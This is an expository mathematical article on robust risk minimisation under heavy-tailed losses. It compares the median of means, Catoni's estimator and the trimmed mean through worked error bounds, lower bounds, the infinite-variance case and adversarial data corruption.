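# Robust empirical risk minimisation for heavy-tailed losses: Catoni's estimator, the median of means and their limits

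## Learning by minimising average loss, and what heavy tails do to it

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for learning from data that chooses, from a set of candidate predictors, the one with the smallest average loss on the sample. Least-squares regression and many classification and clustering methods are examples. ERM works when the average loss on the sample is close to the expected loss on new data, and the classical theory proves this for losses that are bounded or have tails as thin as a Gaussian's. That theory does not cover heavy-tailed data, in which a few observations can outweigh all the rest. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, proposed minimising a robust estimate of each predictor's expected loss instead of the average. Other authors compare predictors in pairs, or identify problems in which the plain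 average works well enough.

### Risk, and a factor of two

An insurer wants to predict the cost of a claim, a real number $Y$, from the policy details $Z$. A predictor $g$ turns $Z$ into a number $g(Z)$, and a loss measures how far that number is from $Y$, for example the squared loss $(g(Z)-Y)^2$ or the absolute loss $|g(Z)-Y|$. Let $X=(Z,Y)$, and let $f(X)$ be the loss of one predictor on that pair. Each predictor has its own loss function $f$, and the set $\mathcal F$ of these functions is the function class. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a new claim, $R(f)=\mathbb E f(X)$. Its excess risk is $R(f)-R(f^*)$, where $f^*$ has the smallest risk in the class.

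The insurer cannot compute $R$, which depends on an unknown distribution, but has $n$ independent past claims $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from that distribution. ERM picks the function $\hat f$ that minimises the average $\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i)$. To see how bad this choice can be, split its excess risk into three differences:

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\big[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat R(f^*)-R(f^*)\big].$$

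The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat f$ minimises $\hat R$. Neither of the others can exceed the uniform deviation, the largest gap between estimated and true risk over the whole class. So

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le 2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|.$$

The same inequality holds if we replace the average $\hat R$ with any other estimate of the risk and minimise that instead, so a better estimate of a mean could give a better learning method.

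But the inequality can be loose. One very large claim raises the loss of every predictor, which distorts all the risk estimates. Since ERM uses only the ranking of the predictors, and that may hardly change, the effect on its choice can be small. With absolute loss, the losses of two predictors on the same claim differ by at most as much as their predictions do, however large the claim.

### Moments, and what squaring does to them

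The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a heavy tail. A Pareto variable $Y$ with smallest value $y_0$ and tail index $a$ satisfies $\mathbb P(Y>y)=(y_0/y)^a$ for $y\ge y_0$. Its $k$-th moment is

$$\mathbb E Y^k=y_0^k+\int_{y_0}^\infty k\,y^{k-1}\Big(\frac{y_0}{y}\Big)^a dy .$$

The integrand falls off like $y^{k-1-a}$, so the integral is finite exactly when $k<a$, in which case the moment equals $\frac{a}{a-k}\,y_0^k$. A variable with tail index 3 therefore has a finite mean and variance but no finite third moment, and one with index 1.5 has a finite mean but no finite variance.

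Squaring halves the index. Since $\mathbb P(Y^2>t)=\mathbb P(Y>\sqrt t)=(y_0^2/t)^{a/2}$, the square of a Pareto variable is again Pareto, with index $a/2$. If the predictions are bounded, the tail of the loss comes from $Y$ alone, and the choice of loss function matters a good deal:

| Tail index of the response $Y$ | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | index 5, finite variance | index 2.5, finite variance |
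| 3 | index 3, finite variance | index 1.5, finite mean only |
| 1.5 | index 1.5, finite mean only | index 0.75, infinite risk |

Outside the Pareto family too, the squared loss with bounded predictions has finite variance only if $Y$ has a finite fourth moment. Brownlees and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on $\mathbb E Y^2$ for absolute loss and on $\mathbb E Y^4$ for squared loss. If $\mathbb E Y^4\le\sigma^2$ and no prediction exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the variance of the squared loss is at most $v=8\sigma^2+8B^4$.

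### The average of losses that have only a variance

Fix one predictor and suppose that its loss has variance at most $v$, with no further assumption. The average of $n$ independent losses has variance at most $v/n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a variable strays from its mean by $t$ or more is at most its variance divided by $t^2$, so

$$\mathbb P\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge t\big)\le \frac{v}{nt^2}.$$

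Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives an error of at most $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For Gaussian losses the error is at most $\sqrt{2v\log(2/\delta)/n}$ with the same probability. Both bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, but they depend differently on $\delta$. With $n=1000$, $v=1$ and a failure probability of 1%, the Chebyshev bound is 0.32 and the Gaussian bound is 0.10. At a failure probability of one in a million, they are 32 and 0.17.

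Chebyshev's inequality uses so little information that one might expect it to be loose. In the worst case it is nearly exact, as Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, showed with a distribution on three points. The variable equals $nt$ or $-nt$ with probability $v/(2n^2t^2)$ each, and otherwise it is 0. Its variance is $v$. If exactly one of the $n$ observations is non-zero, the average lands exactly $t$ away from the true mean, and this happens with probability close to $v/(nt^2)$, the Chebyshev bound itself. Catoni's formal statement is that for $\delta\le 1/e$ some distribution with variance $v$ produces, with probability at least $\delta$, an error of at least

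$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n\delta}}\Big(1-\frac{e\delta}{n}\Big)^{(n-1)/2},$$

and at $\delta=0.01$ the correction factor is about 0.99.

The distribution on which the empirical mean performs badly changes with $n$ and $\delta$. For any one distribution with a finite variance, the central limit theorem eventually restores Gaussian behaviour at a fixed $\delta$, but Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, point out that this asymptotic result does not bound the error at a given sample size. Other mean estimators, including Catoni's and the median of means, achieve the $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ dependence assuming only a finite variance.

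This carries over directly to learning. Suppose the insurer uses only constant predictions, $g(Z)=c$, with squared loss. The risk of $c$ is $\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(c-\mathbb E Y)^2$. The average loss is smallest when $c$ is the sample mean of the claims, so the excess risk of ERM is exactly the squared error of the sample mean. Suppose $Y$ has Catoni's distribution with variance 1, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. The extreme values are then $\pm1000$, with a combined probability of one in a million. About one sample in a hundred contains such a value. In those samples the chosen constant is off by 0.1, and the excess risk is 0.01. A Gaussian response with the same variance would keep the excess risk below 0.0007 in 99 samples out of 100. The example also shows that the factor-two inequality is wasteful, because the excess risk depends on the second moment of $Y$, whereas bounding the deviation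 of each average loss by Chebyshev's inequality requires a fourth moment.

### From one predictor to a whole class

The uniform deviation concerns all predictors at once. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the union bound is enough to control it, because the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If each estimate fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, the probability of any failure is at most $\delta$. The error then grows with $N$ only as $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)}$ under a Gaussian-type bound, but as $\sqrt{N/\delta}$ under Chebyshev's. With $n=10{,}000$, $v=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from one predictor to a thousand raises the Gaussian-type error from 0.027 to 0.046 and the Chebyshev error from 0.045 to 1.4. A method that has to estimate a thousand risks together therefore needs high confidence for each one.

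Most classes are infinite. The covering number $N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. For example, suppose the claims are scaled to lie in $[0,1]$ and the class consists of the constant predictions $c\in[0,1]$ under absolute loss. Changing $c$ by 0.1 changes each loss by at most 0.1, so the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the class at distance 0.1. We can then apply the union bound to those five and add a small allowance for the distance to the nearest one.

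With squared loss and unbounded claims, the losses of $c$ and $c'$ differ by $|c-c'|\,|c+c'-2Y|$, which has no upper limit. If distance is defined as the largest difference over all possible data, no finite cover exists at any $\varepsilon$. A common alternative is the empirical distance, the root mean square difference on the sample, $d_X(f,f')=\big(\frac1n\sum_i (f(X_i)-f'(X_i))^2\big)^{1/2}$.

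A cover at a single distance still loses something, because the union bound treats neighbouring functions as if their errors were unrelated. Chaining avoids most of this loss. It approaches each function in steps, first through a coarse cover, then through one at half the distance, then half again. A step at distance $2^{-j}$ is the difference of two similar functions, and its average fluctuates by only about $2^{-j}/\sqrt n$. The union bound at that level multiplies this by the square root of the log of the number of steps. Adding up the levels turns the sum into an integral over $\varepsilon$. The result is the classical benchmark, Dudley's entropy bound, which Brownlees and colleagues state for losses with values in $[0,1]$ as

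$$\mathbb E R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le \frac{c_0}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbb E\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon ,$$

where $c_0$ is a universal constant and the covering numbers refer to the empirical distance. For the constant predictions under absolute loss, $N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)\le 1/\varepsilon$ and the integral is at most $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.89$. The expected excess risk is thus at most a constant over $\sqrt n$, although the class is infinite.

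A sharper version, due to Talagrand, replaces the integral by the functional $\gamma_2$. Cut the class into at most $2^{2^j}$ cells at stage $j$, each stage refining the one before, and let $A_j(f)$ be the cell that contains $f$. For $\beta=1$ or $2$,

$$\gamma_\beta(\mathcal F,d)=\inf\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/\beta}\,\operatorname{diam}A_j(f),$$

with the infimum over all such sequences of partitions. For the interval $[0,1]$, equal cells give $\gamma_2\le\frac12+\frac{\sqrt2}{4}+\frac{2}{16}+\dots\approx0.99$. The functional $\gamma_1$ puts more weight on the fine stages; it comes in when differences between functions have tails heavier than Gaussian ones.

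Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class of functions by how well they can match random noise. Each observation $X_i$ is given an independent random sign $s_i=\pm1$, and the complexity is the expected value of the largest signed average $\frac1n\sum_i s_if(X_i)$ over functions $f$ in the class. A single function has complexity 0, since the signs cancel in expectation. The class containing only the constant functions 0 and 1 has complexity about $0.4/\sqrt n$. If the class is so rich that, for every pattern of signs, some function equals 1 at the pluses and 0 at the minuses, the complexity is $\frac12$ at any sample size.

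Symmetrisation relates Rademacher complexity to risk by introducing a second sample $X_1',\dots,X_n'$ from the same distribution. The difference $f(X_i)-f(X_i')$ is distributed symmetrically about zero, so multiplying it by a random sign doesn't change its distribution. It follows that the expected maximum of $R(f)-\hat R(f)$ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. The same bound holds for the expected excess risk of ERM, because the last bracket in the three-way split has mean zero.

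Symmetrisation does not require bounded losses, but boundedness matters in two other steps. First, it keeps the empirical distances at most 1, whereas under squared loss a single enormous claim increases the distance between every two constants. Second, it turns a bound on the expectation into one that holds with high probability. When losses lie in $[0,1]$, replacing one observation changes each average by at most $1/n$, so the uniform deviation exceeds its expectation by more than $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the losses are only known to have finite variance, one observation can change an average by any amount, and the error can again be of order $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$.

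### Where heavy tails occur

Early evidence of heavy tails came from finance, where Mandelbrot and Fama documented power laws in asset prices in the 1960s. Current estimates of the tail index for share indices are close to 3. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) reports that daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 fit this value. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) gives 2.69 for daily losses on the S&P 500 when estimated from the 50 largest losses, and 2.85 from the 500 largest. According to *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024), the pattern appears to hold for returns over periods from 15 seconds to a few days, across countries and company sizes. A tail index near 3 is a problem for least squares because the squared loss then has a finite mean but infinite variance. Successive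 returns are also not independent, so theorems for independent data apply to them only loosely.

The newer evidence concerns gradient noise in neural network training, the difference between the gradient on a small batch of data and the gradient on all of it. In *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026) trained a language model with 70 million parameters under a series of matrix norms indexed by $r$. Their theory predicts gains from raising $r$ up to about $p/(p-1)$, where $p$ is the order of the highest finite moment of the noise, and little beyond. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 89 at $r=1$ to 34.5 at $r=3$ and then levelled off near 33. Since $r=3$ corresponds to $p=1.5$, they inferred a tail index of about 1.5. This is indirect evidence from one small model and one dataset.

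Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, estimated the index from the noise itself in a model with 287 million parameters. Their estimator measures how fast sums of noise coordinates grow with the number of terms, and gives a value near 2 for independent coordinates with finite variance. The estimates were near 2 for the attention matrices and between 1.18 and 1.27 for one group of matrices in the feed-forward layers. Positive correlation between coordinates would also lower the estimate, so the small values do not prove that the variance is infinite. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reports heavy-tailed noise when pretraining nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text, and the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. All three studies concern gradients. A loss can have finite variance even where its gradient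 noise does not, so the studies bear more directly on methods that average gradients than on the average loss.

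## Estimating a single mean from heavy-tailed data

Estimating the risk of one fixed predictor means estimating the mean of a real-valued variable. Write $W_i=f(X_i)$ for the losses of that predictor on the $n$ observations, $\mu$ for their mean and $v$ for a bound on their variance. In the worst case, the plain average misses $\mu$ by about $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$ with probability $\delta$. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* proves that no estimator can guarantee better accuracy than the average achieves on Gaussian data. For every estimator, there is a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$ on which the estimate errs by a given amount, in one of the two directions, at least as often as the average does. With $n=1{,}008$ and $\delta=0.001$, split evenly between the two directions, this gives a lower bound of 0.104 standard deviations on the error, while Chebyshev's inequality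 gives an upper bound of 1.00 for the average. The median of means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean all come within a constant factor of the lower bound for every distribution with finite variance, but the constants differ considerably.

### The median of means

The median-of-means estimator splits the $n$ observations into $K$ blocks of $m=n/K$, averages each block, and takes the median of the $K$ averages. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to work by Nemirovsky and Yudin on stochastic optimisation, by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani on sampling from large discrete structures, and by Alon, Matias and Szegedy on sketching algorithms, which summarise long streams of data in little memory. If a randomised algorithm is right most of the time, one can run it repeatedly and take the median answer. A statistician has only one sample, so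 splitting it into blocks replaces the repeated runs.

The proof has two steps. A block average has mean $\mu$ and variance at most $v/m$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies more than $2\sqrt{v/m}$ from $\mu$ with probability at most $1/4$. Call such a block bad. The median can lie that far from $\mu$ only if at least half of the blocks are bad. The blocks are independent, so the number of bad ones behaves at worst like a binomial variable with $K$ trials and success probability $1/4$, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it exceeds its expectation $K/4$ by another $K/4$:

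$$\mathbb P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|>2\sqrt{v/m}\big)\le\mathbb P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,\tfrac14)\ge \tfrac K2\big)\le e^{-K/8}.$$

With $K=\lceil 8\log(1/\delta)\rceil$ the right-hand side is at most $\delta$, and since $m=n/K$ the error is about $\sqrt{32\,v\log(1/\delta)/n}$. We need Chebyshev's inequality only to show that each block mean is within this error with probability at least 75%, and the binomial step then raises the confidence to at least $1-\delta$ for their median.

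For $n=1{,}008$ and $\delta=0.001$ we get $8\log 1000=55.3$, hence 56 blocks of 18 and an error of $2/\sqrt{18}=0.47$ standard deviations. Using far fewer blocks gives a similar bound. Devroye and colleagues use only $\lceil\log(1/\delta)\rceil$ blocks, here 7 blocks of 144, and allow each block average to deviate from the mean by $2e\sqrt{v/m}$. A block average exceeds this allowance with probability at most $1/(4e^2)\approx0.034$, so most of them exceed it with probability at most $e^{-7}<\delta$, and the error is 0.45 standard deviations.

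Both figures are pessimistic because they assume the worst case of Chebyshev's inequality in every block. When the losses have a finite third moment, the block averages are nearly Gaussian. For this case, Lugosi and Mendelson report Minsker and Strawn's result that the estimator's variance approaches $\pi/2$ times that of the plain average if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. A typical error is then about 25% larger than the plain average's.

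### Catoni's estimator

The average is the value of $\theta$ that solves $\sum_i(W_i-\theta)=0$, an equation in which a distant observation counts in full. Catoni's estimator $\hat\mu$ solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(\alpha(W_i-\theta)\big)=0,\qquad \phi(x)=\begin{cases}\log(1+x+x^2/2)&x\ge0\\-\log(1-x+x^2/2)&x<0.\end{cases}$$

Near zero, $\phi(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, and for large $|x|$ its magnitude grows only like $2\log|x|$. The scale $\alpha$ sets where this transition occurs. The sum strictly decreases in $\theta$, so the equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by bisection.

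The particular form of $\phi$ comes from the proof. The usual route to a $\log(1/\delta)$ bound applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of a sum. For heavy-tailed losses the expectation of that exponential is infinite. Catoni's function avoids this, because $e^{\phi(x)}$ never exceeds $1+x+x^2/2$ and $e^{-\phi(x)}$ never exceeds $1-x+x^2/2$. The first fact is an upper bound on $\phi$ and the second a lower bound. Both can hold at once because the product of the two polynomials is $1+x^4/4$, which is never below 1. The expectation of a quadratic polynomial is finite as soon as the variance is. Since the observations are independent,

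$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(\sum_i\phi(\alpha(W_i-\theta))\Big)\le\Big(1+\alpha(\mu-\theta)+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\big[v+(\mu-\theta)^2\big]\Big)^n\le\exp\Big(n\alpha(\mu-\theta)+\tfrac{n\alpha^2}{2}\big[v+(\mu-\theta)^2\big]\Big).$$

Now put $\theta=\mu+t$ and write $\ell=\log(2/\delta)$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ the sum at this point is less than

$$-n\alpha t+\tfrac{n\alpha^2}{2}(v+t^2)+\ell .$$

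If this expression is zero or negative, the sum has already changed sign at $\mu+t$, so the root $\hat\mu$ lies below $\mu+t$. The same argument at $\mu-t$ covers the other direction. All we need, then, is

$$t\ge\frac\alpha2(v+t^2)+\frac{\ell}{n\alpha}.$$

The first term on the right is the price of truncation and grows with $\alpha$; the other comes from random fluctuation and shrinks with it. They balance at $\alpha=\sqrt{2\ell/(n(v+t^2))}$. Substituting this value and solving for $t$ gives, for $n>2\ell$,

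$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta)}{n-2\log(2/\delta)}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson states the bound with $\log(1/\delta)$ and probability $1-2\delta$, so a total failure probability of 0.001 means inserting 0.0005 there. The result is 0.124 standard deviations, within a fifth of the Gaussian floor. The constant $\sqrt2$ cannot be improved, because the Gaussian floor has the same constant when $\delta$ is small.

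In this example $\alpha$ is 0.122 divided by the standard deviation, so the truncation is gentle. An observation 8 standard deviations from the centre keeps 92% of its weight, and one 57 standard deviations away keeps about half. A single observation 1,000 standard deviations out shifts the plain average by 0.99 standard deviations and Catoni's estimate by about 0.07.

### The trimmed mean

The oldest remedy is to discard the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest values and average the rest. Trimming too little leaves extreme values in, while trimming too much biases the estimate when the distribution is skewed. A $k$ of order $\log(1/\delta)$ keeps both effects small.

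Let $\varepsilon=k/n$ be the fraction that we trim at each end. Consider the level that a loss exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The number of observations above it has expectation $\varepsilon n=k$, and when $k$ is at least a few times $\log(1/\delta)$, Bernstein's inequality (a bound for sums of bounded variables that takes their variance into account) keeps such counts within a factor of two of their expectations. So the $k$-th largest observation lies between the levels that a loss exceeds with probability $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second of these levels is at most $\sqrt{2v/\varepsilon}$ above $\mu$. What remains after trimming is thus effectively a sample of bounded variables, for which Bernstein's inequality gives an error of about

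$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2v}{\varepsilon}}\,\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

The last term is at most of the same order as the one before it when $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$. The bias is at most of order $\sqrt{v\varepsilon}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the part of the distribution that we cut off. This bound stays within the order of those terms only if $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

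Lugosi and Mendelson prove this for a variant that is easier to analyse. It uses half of the data to set the two cut-offs and averages the other half, moving values beyond a cut-off to that cut-off instead of discarding them. Oliveira and Orenstein showed in 2019 that the classical trimmed mean also has sub-Gaussian error. The survey's error bound has a large constant. With $N$ observations in each half, it is $9\sqrt{v\log(8/\delta)/N}$, which for our 1,008 observations is 1.20 standard deviations, worse than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average.

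That proof also contains an error. In units of $\sqrt{v\log(8/\delta)/N}$, it gives the sum of the biases from the two tails as 6, but its choice of $\varepsilon$ gives 13. The final constant of 9 still holds for moderate trimming, because cutting the upper tail lowers the mean and cutting the lower tail raises it. The total bias is therefore at most the larger of the two, which is below 4 by a direct estimate.

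The table compares the guarantees for 1,008 observations, in standard deviations.

| Bound | $\delta=0.001$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Chebyshev) | 1.00 | 31.5 |
| Trimmed mean (survey's variant) | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Median of means | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian floor | 0.10 | 0.15 |

These numbers are worst-case bounds, so the differences between them reflect how tight the available proofs are at least as much as how good the estimators are. In particular, the high constant for the trimmed mean is a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary data.

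### Choosing δ in advance, and the variance

The median of means and the trimmed mean require a choice of $\delta$ but no information about the variance. Catoni's $\alpha$ depends on both $\delta$ and $v$. An upper bound on the variance is enough, but a bound four times too large doubles the guaranteed error.

When no bound on the variance is known, *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* uses Lepski's method, which computes a confidence interval for each of a range of candidate variances, finds the smallest interval that intersects all the larger ones, and reports its midpoint. This roughly doubles the error bound, which the user cannot calculate because it depends on the true variance.

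Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nv)}$ removes $\delta$ from Catoni's estimator, but the error bound is then proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of its square root. In our example, the bound rises from 0.12 to 0.19 at $\delta=0.001$, and from 0.17 to 0.35 at $\delta=10^{-6}$.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if finite variance is the only assumption. Devroye and colleagues proved that no single estimator can have sub-Gaussian error at all confidence levels for all such distributions. Lugosi and Mendelson give a short version of the argument with Poisson counts. Suppose each observation is a Poisson variable with mean either $1/n$ or $c/n$, for some large integer $c$. If the counts add up to exactly $c$, their spread over the $n$ observations has the same distribution in both cases, so it gives no information about which mean is right.

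If the mean is $c/n$, a sample total of $c$ is common, so an estimator that is accurate at a moderate $\delta$ must return something near $c/n$ on most such samples. If the mean is $1/n$, a total of $c$ has probability below $1/c!$. An estimator that is also accurate at a tiny $\delta$ may be wrong only on even rarer events, so it must return something near $1/n$. No estimator can do both when $c$ is large enough. The proof takes $c=L^3+1$, where $L\ge50$ is the constant in the sub-Gaussian bound.

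The two Poisson distributions differ in variance by a factor of $c$, so knowing the variance approximately would remove the difficulty. Devroye and colleagues show that if the standard deviation lies between known values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, one estimator works for every $\delta$ down to about $e^{-n/2}$, with a constant proportional to $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. Their construction, which resembles Lepski's, computes confidence intervals at failure probabilities $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. It starts from the most confident interval, adds less confident ones as long as they all share a point, and reports the midpoint of their intersection.

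Under assumptions on higher moments, an estimator can also work without being tuned to $\delta$. If the third moment is finite, the median of means with about $\sqrt n$ blocks has sub-Gaussian error for every $\delta$ down to $e^{-c_0\sqrt n}$, where $c_0$ depends on the skewness. No method can achieve sub-Gaussian error for $\delta$ much smaller than $e^{-n/2}$. Even when the variance is known, it is impossible for $\delta$ smaller than $e^{-Cn}$, where the constant $C$ depends on $L$.

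### When the variance is infinite

Suppose now that only $v_p=\mathbb E|W-\mu|^p$ is finite, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. Chebyshev's inequality no longer applies to the blocks. In its place we can use the inequality of von Bahr and Esseen. For independent variables $Z_i$ with mean zero and $1\le p\le2$,

$$\mathbb E\Big|\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i\Big|^p\le2\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E|Z_i|^p .$$

At $p=2$ the variances simply add up, and the factor 2 is superfluous. For smaller $p$ the inequality says that, up to this factor, $p$-th moments add up too. Dividing by $m^p$ shows that the average of a block has a $p$-th central moment of at most $2v_p/m^{p-1}$, and by Markov's inequality it strays from $\mu$ by more than $t$ with probability at most $2v_p/(m^{p-1}t^p)$. This equals $1/4$ when $t=(8v_p)^{1/p}m^{-(p-1)/p}$. The binomial step does not change at all, since it requires only that a block is bad with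 probability at most $1/4$. With $K=\lceil8\log(1/\delta)\rceil$ and $m=n/K$, and ignoring the rounding of $K$,

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le 8\,v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, proved a bound of this form for use in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey and the paper by Devroye and colleagues both restate it, with constants that disagree with each other; the 8 obtained here is smaller than either.

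The number of blocks involves neither $p$ nor $v_p$. The user of the median of means can therefore apply the same recipe whether the variance exists or not, and only the guarantee changes. Catoni's estimator needs more help. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Catoni's M-estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*, replace the term $x^2/2$ in $\phi$ by $|x|^p/p$ and repeat the exponential-moment argument, with

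$$\alpha=\frac12\Big(\frac{2p\log(2/\delta)}{n\,v_p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Their bound has the same order, but one must know $p$ and a bound on $v_p$ to compute the estimate.

With $p=1.5$, $v_p=1$ and the same $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the block calculation gives an error of 1.5 and the bound of Chen and colleagues gives 0.46. For the plain average, the von Bahr–Esseen inequality guarantees only an error of at most 15.8. This guarantee cannot be improved by much more than a factor of two, because Chen and colleagues construct a distribution for which the average errs by at least 7.6 with probability 0.001.

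In terms of $n$ alone, all of these bounds shrink at the same slow rate, $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. Robust estimators improve the dependence on $\delta$, from $\delta^{-1/p}$ to a power of $\log(1/\delta)$. They cannot improve the rate in $n$, and a simple pair of distributions shows why. One takes the value $c$ with probability $q$, the other takes $-c$ with probability $q$, and both are otherwise 0. Their means are $cq$ and $-cq$. Choose $q$ so that $(1-q)^n=\delta$, which makes $q$ about $\log(1/\delta)/n$. With probability $\delta$ the sample then consists entirely of zeros, whichever distribution produced it. Any estimator returns some fixed number on that sample, and that number is at least $cq$ away from one of the two means. Since $v_p$ is roughly $c^pq$ for small $q$, the error $cq$ is roughly

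$$v_p^{1/p}\,q^{(p-1)/p}\approx v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

This matches the upper bound up to a constant.

Devroye and colleagues use the same pair of distributions and a slightly different argument to prove their lower bound for all $\delta$ between $2e^{-n/4}$ and $1/2$. The constant in their theorem is only approximate. Their proof sets $q=(2/n)\log(2/\delta)$, which gives the all-zero sample a probability near $\delta^2/4$, but the argument requires $2\delta$. Lugosi and Mendelson repeat the argument for $p=2$ with a $q$ four times smaller. This works for small $\delta$ but yields only about 0.7 of the constant they state.

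The exponent $(p-1)/p$ has a large effect on the amount of data required. Dropping constants and logarithms and measuring the error in units of $v_p^{1/p}$, an error of 0.1 takes $10^{p/(p-1)}$ observations:

| $p$ | Rate | Observations for error 0.1 | Factor needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 4 |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 8 |
| 1.2 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 | 64 |

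The middle row is close to the case of squared loss on share returns, where the loss has a tail index near 1.5.

### Corrupted data

So far every observation has come from the distribution of interest. Suppose instead that an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to $\eta n$ observations with arbitrary values. More data cannot remove the resulting error. For example, take a variable that equals $(v_p/\eta)^{1/p}$ with probability $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. About $\eta n$ observations are non-zero, and the adversary can set them all to zero. The sample then looks as if the variable were always 0, although its true mean is $v_p^{1/p}\eta^{1-1/p}$. With finite variance and 1% corruption, this mean is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

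According to Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, the best achievable error for one mean is, up to constants,

$$\inf_{1\le p\le2}v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1-1/p}+\ \inf_{p\ge1}v_p^{1/p}\,\eta^{1-1/p}.$$

The random fluctuation term stops improving at $p=2$, but the corruption term continues to improve with higher moments. If $v_4^{1/4}=1$, for example, 1% corruption adds an error of about 0.03 instead of 0.1. The trimmed mean attains the whole bound if the user trims on the order of $\eta n+\log(1/\delta)$ points at each end. The user must supply $\eta$ and $\delta$ but need not know which moments are finite. Oliveira and Resende mainly study estimating many means at once, where the trimmed mean keeps this dependence on $\eta$.

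The median of means resists corruption because each replaced observation affects only one block. Replacing $\eta n$ observations therefore corrupts at most $\eta n$ blocks, and the median remains accurate as long as fewer than half the blocks are either corrupted or inaccurate by chance. This requires $K$ of order $\log(1/\delta)+\eta n$. Each block then contains at most about $1/\eta$ observations, and Chebyshev's inequality gives an error of order $\sqrt{v(\log(1/\delta)/n+\eta)}$.

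*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that the median of means is as good as the trimmed mean, in order of magnitude, for distributions with finite variance and for those with only a finite $p$-th moment. This had been an open question outside the Gaussian case. The theorem allows up to 40% corruption at every $p$, while the known results for Catoni's estimator allow up to 36% at $p=2$, 26% at $p=1.5$ and 16% at $p=1.1$.

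However, their constants are impractical. With the theorem's parameter set to permit 40% corruption, the rule for $K$ gives 761 blocks for 1,008 observations and $\delta=0.001$. Each block then holds one observation, and the estimator is the sample median.

For light-tailed distributions, the median of means can be less accurate than the trimmed mean. De Juan and Mazuelas show that for sub-exponential distributions, whose tails decay at least as fast as an exponential's, the median of means can reach an error of order $\eta^{2/3}$, and that for some of them no choice of $K$ does better. The trimmed mean achieves $\eta\log(1/\eta)$. A rough calculation explains the exponent $2/3$. In units of the standard deviation, averages over blocks of length $m$ have a spread of about $1/\sqrt m$. If the adversary corrupts a fraction $\eta m$ of the blocks, the median moves by about $\eta m/\sqrt m=\eta\sqrt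 m$, which is smaller for short blocks. But when the distribution is skewed, the median of a block average differs from its mean by about $1/m$, which is smaller for long blocks. The sum $\eta\sqrt m+1/m$ is smallest for $m$ near $\eta^{-2/3}$, where both terms are of order $\eta^{2/3}$.

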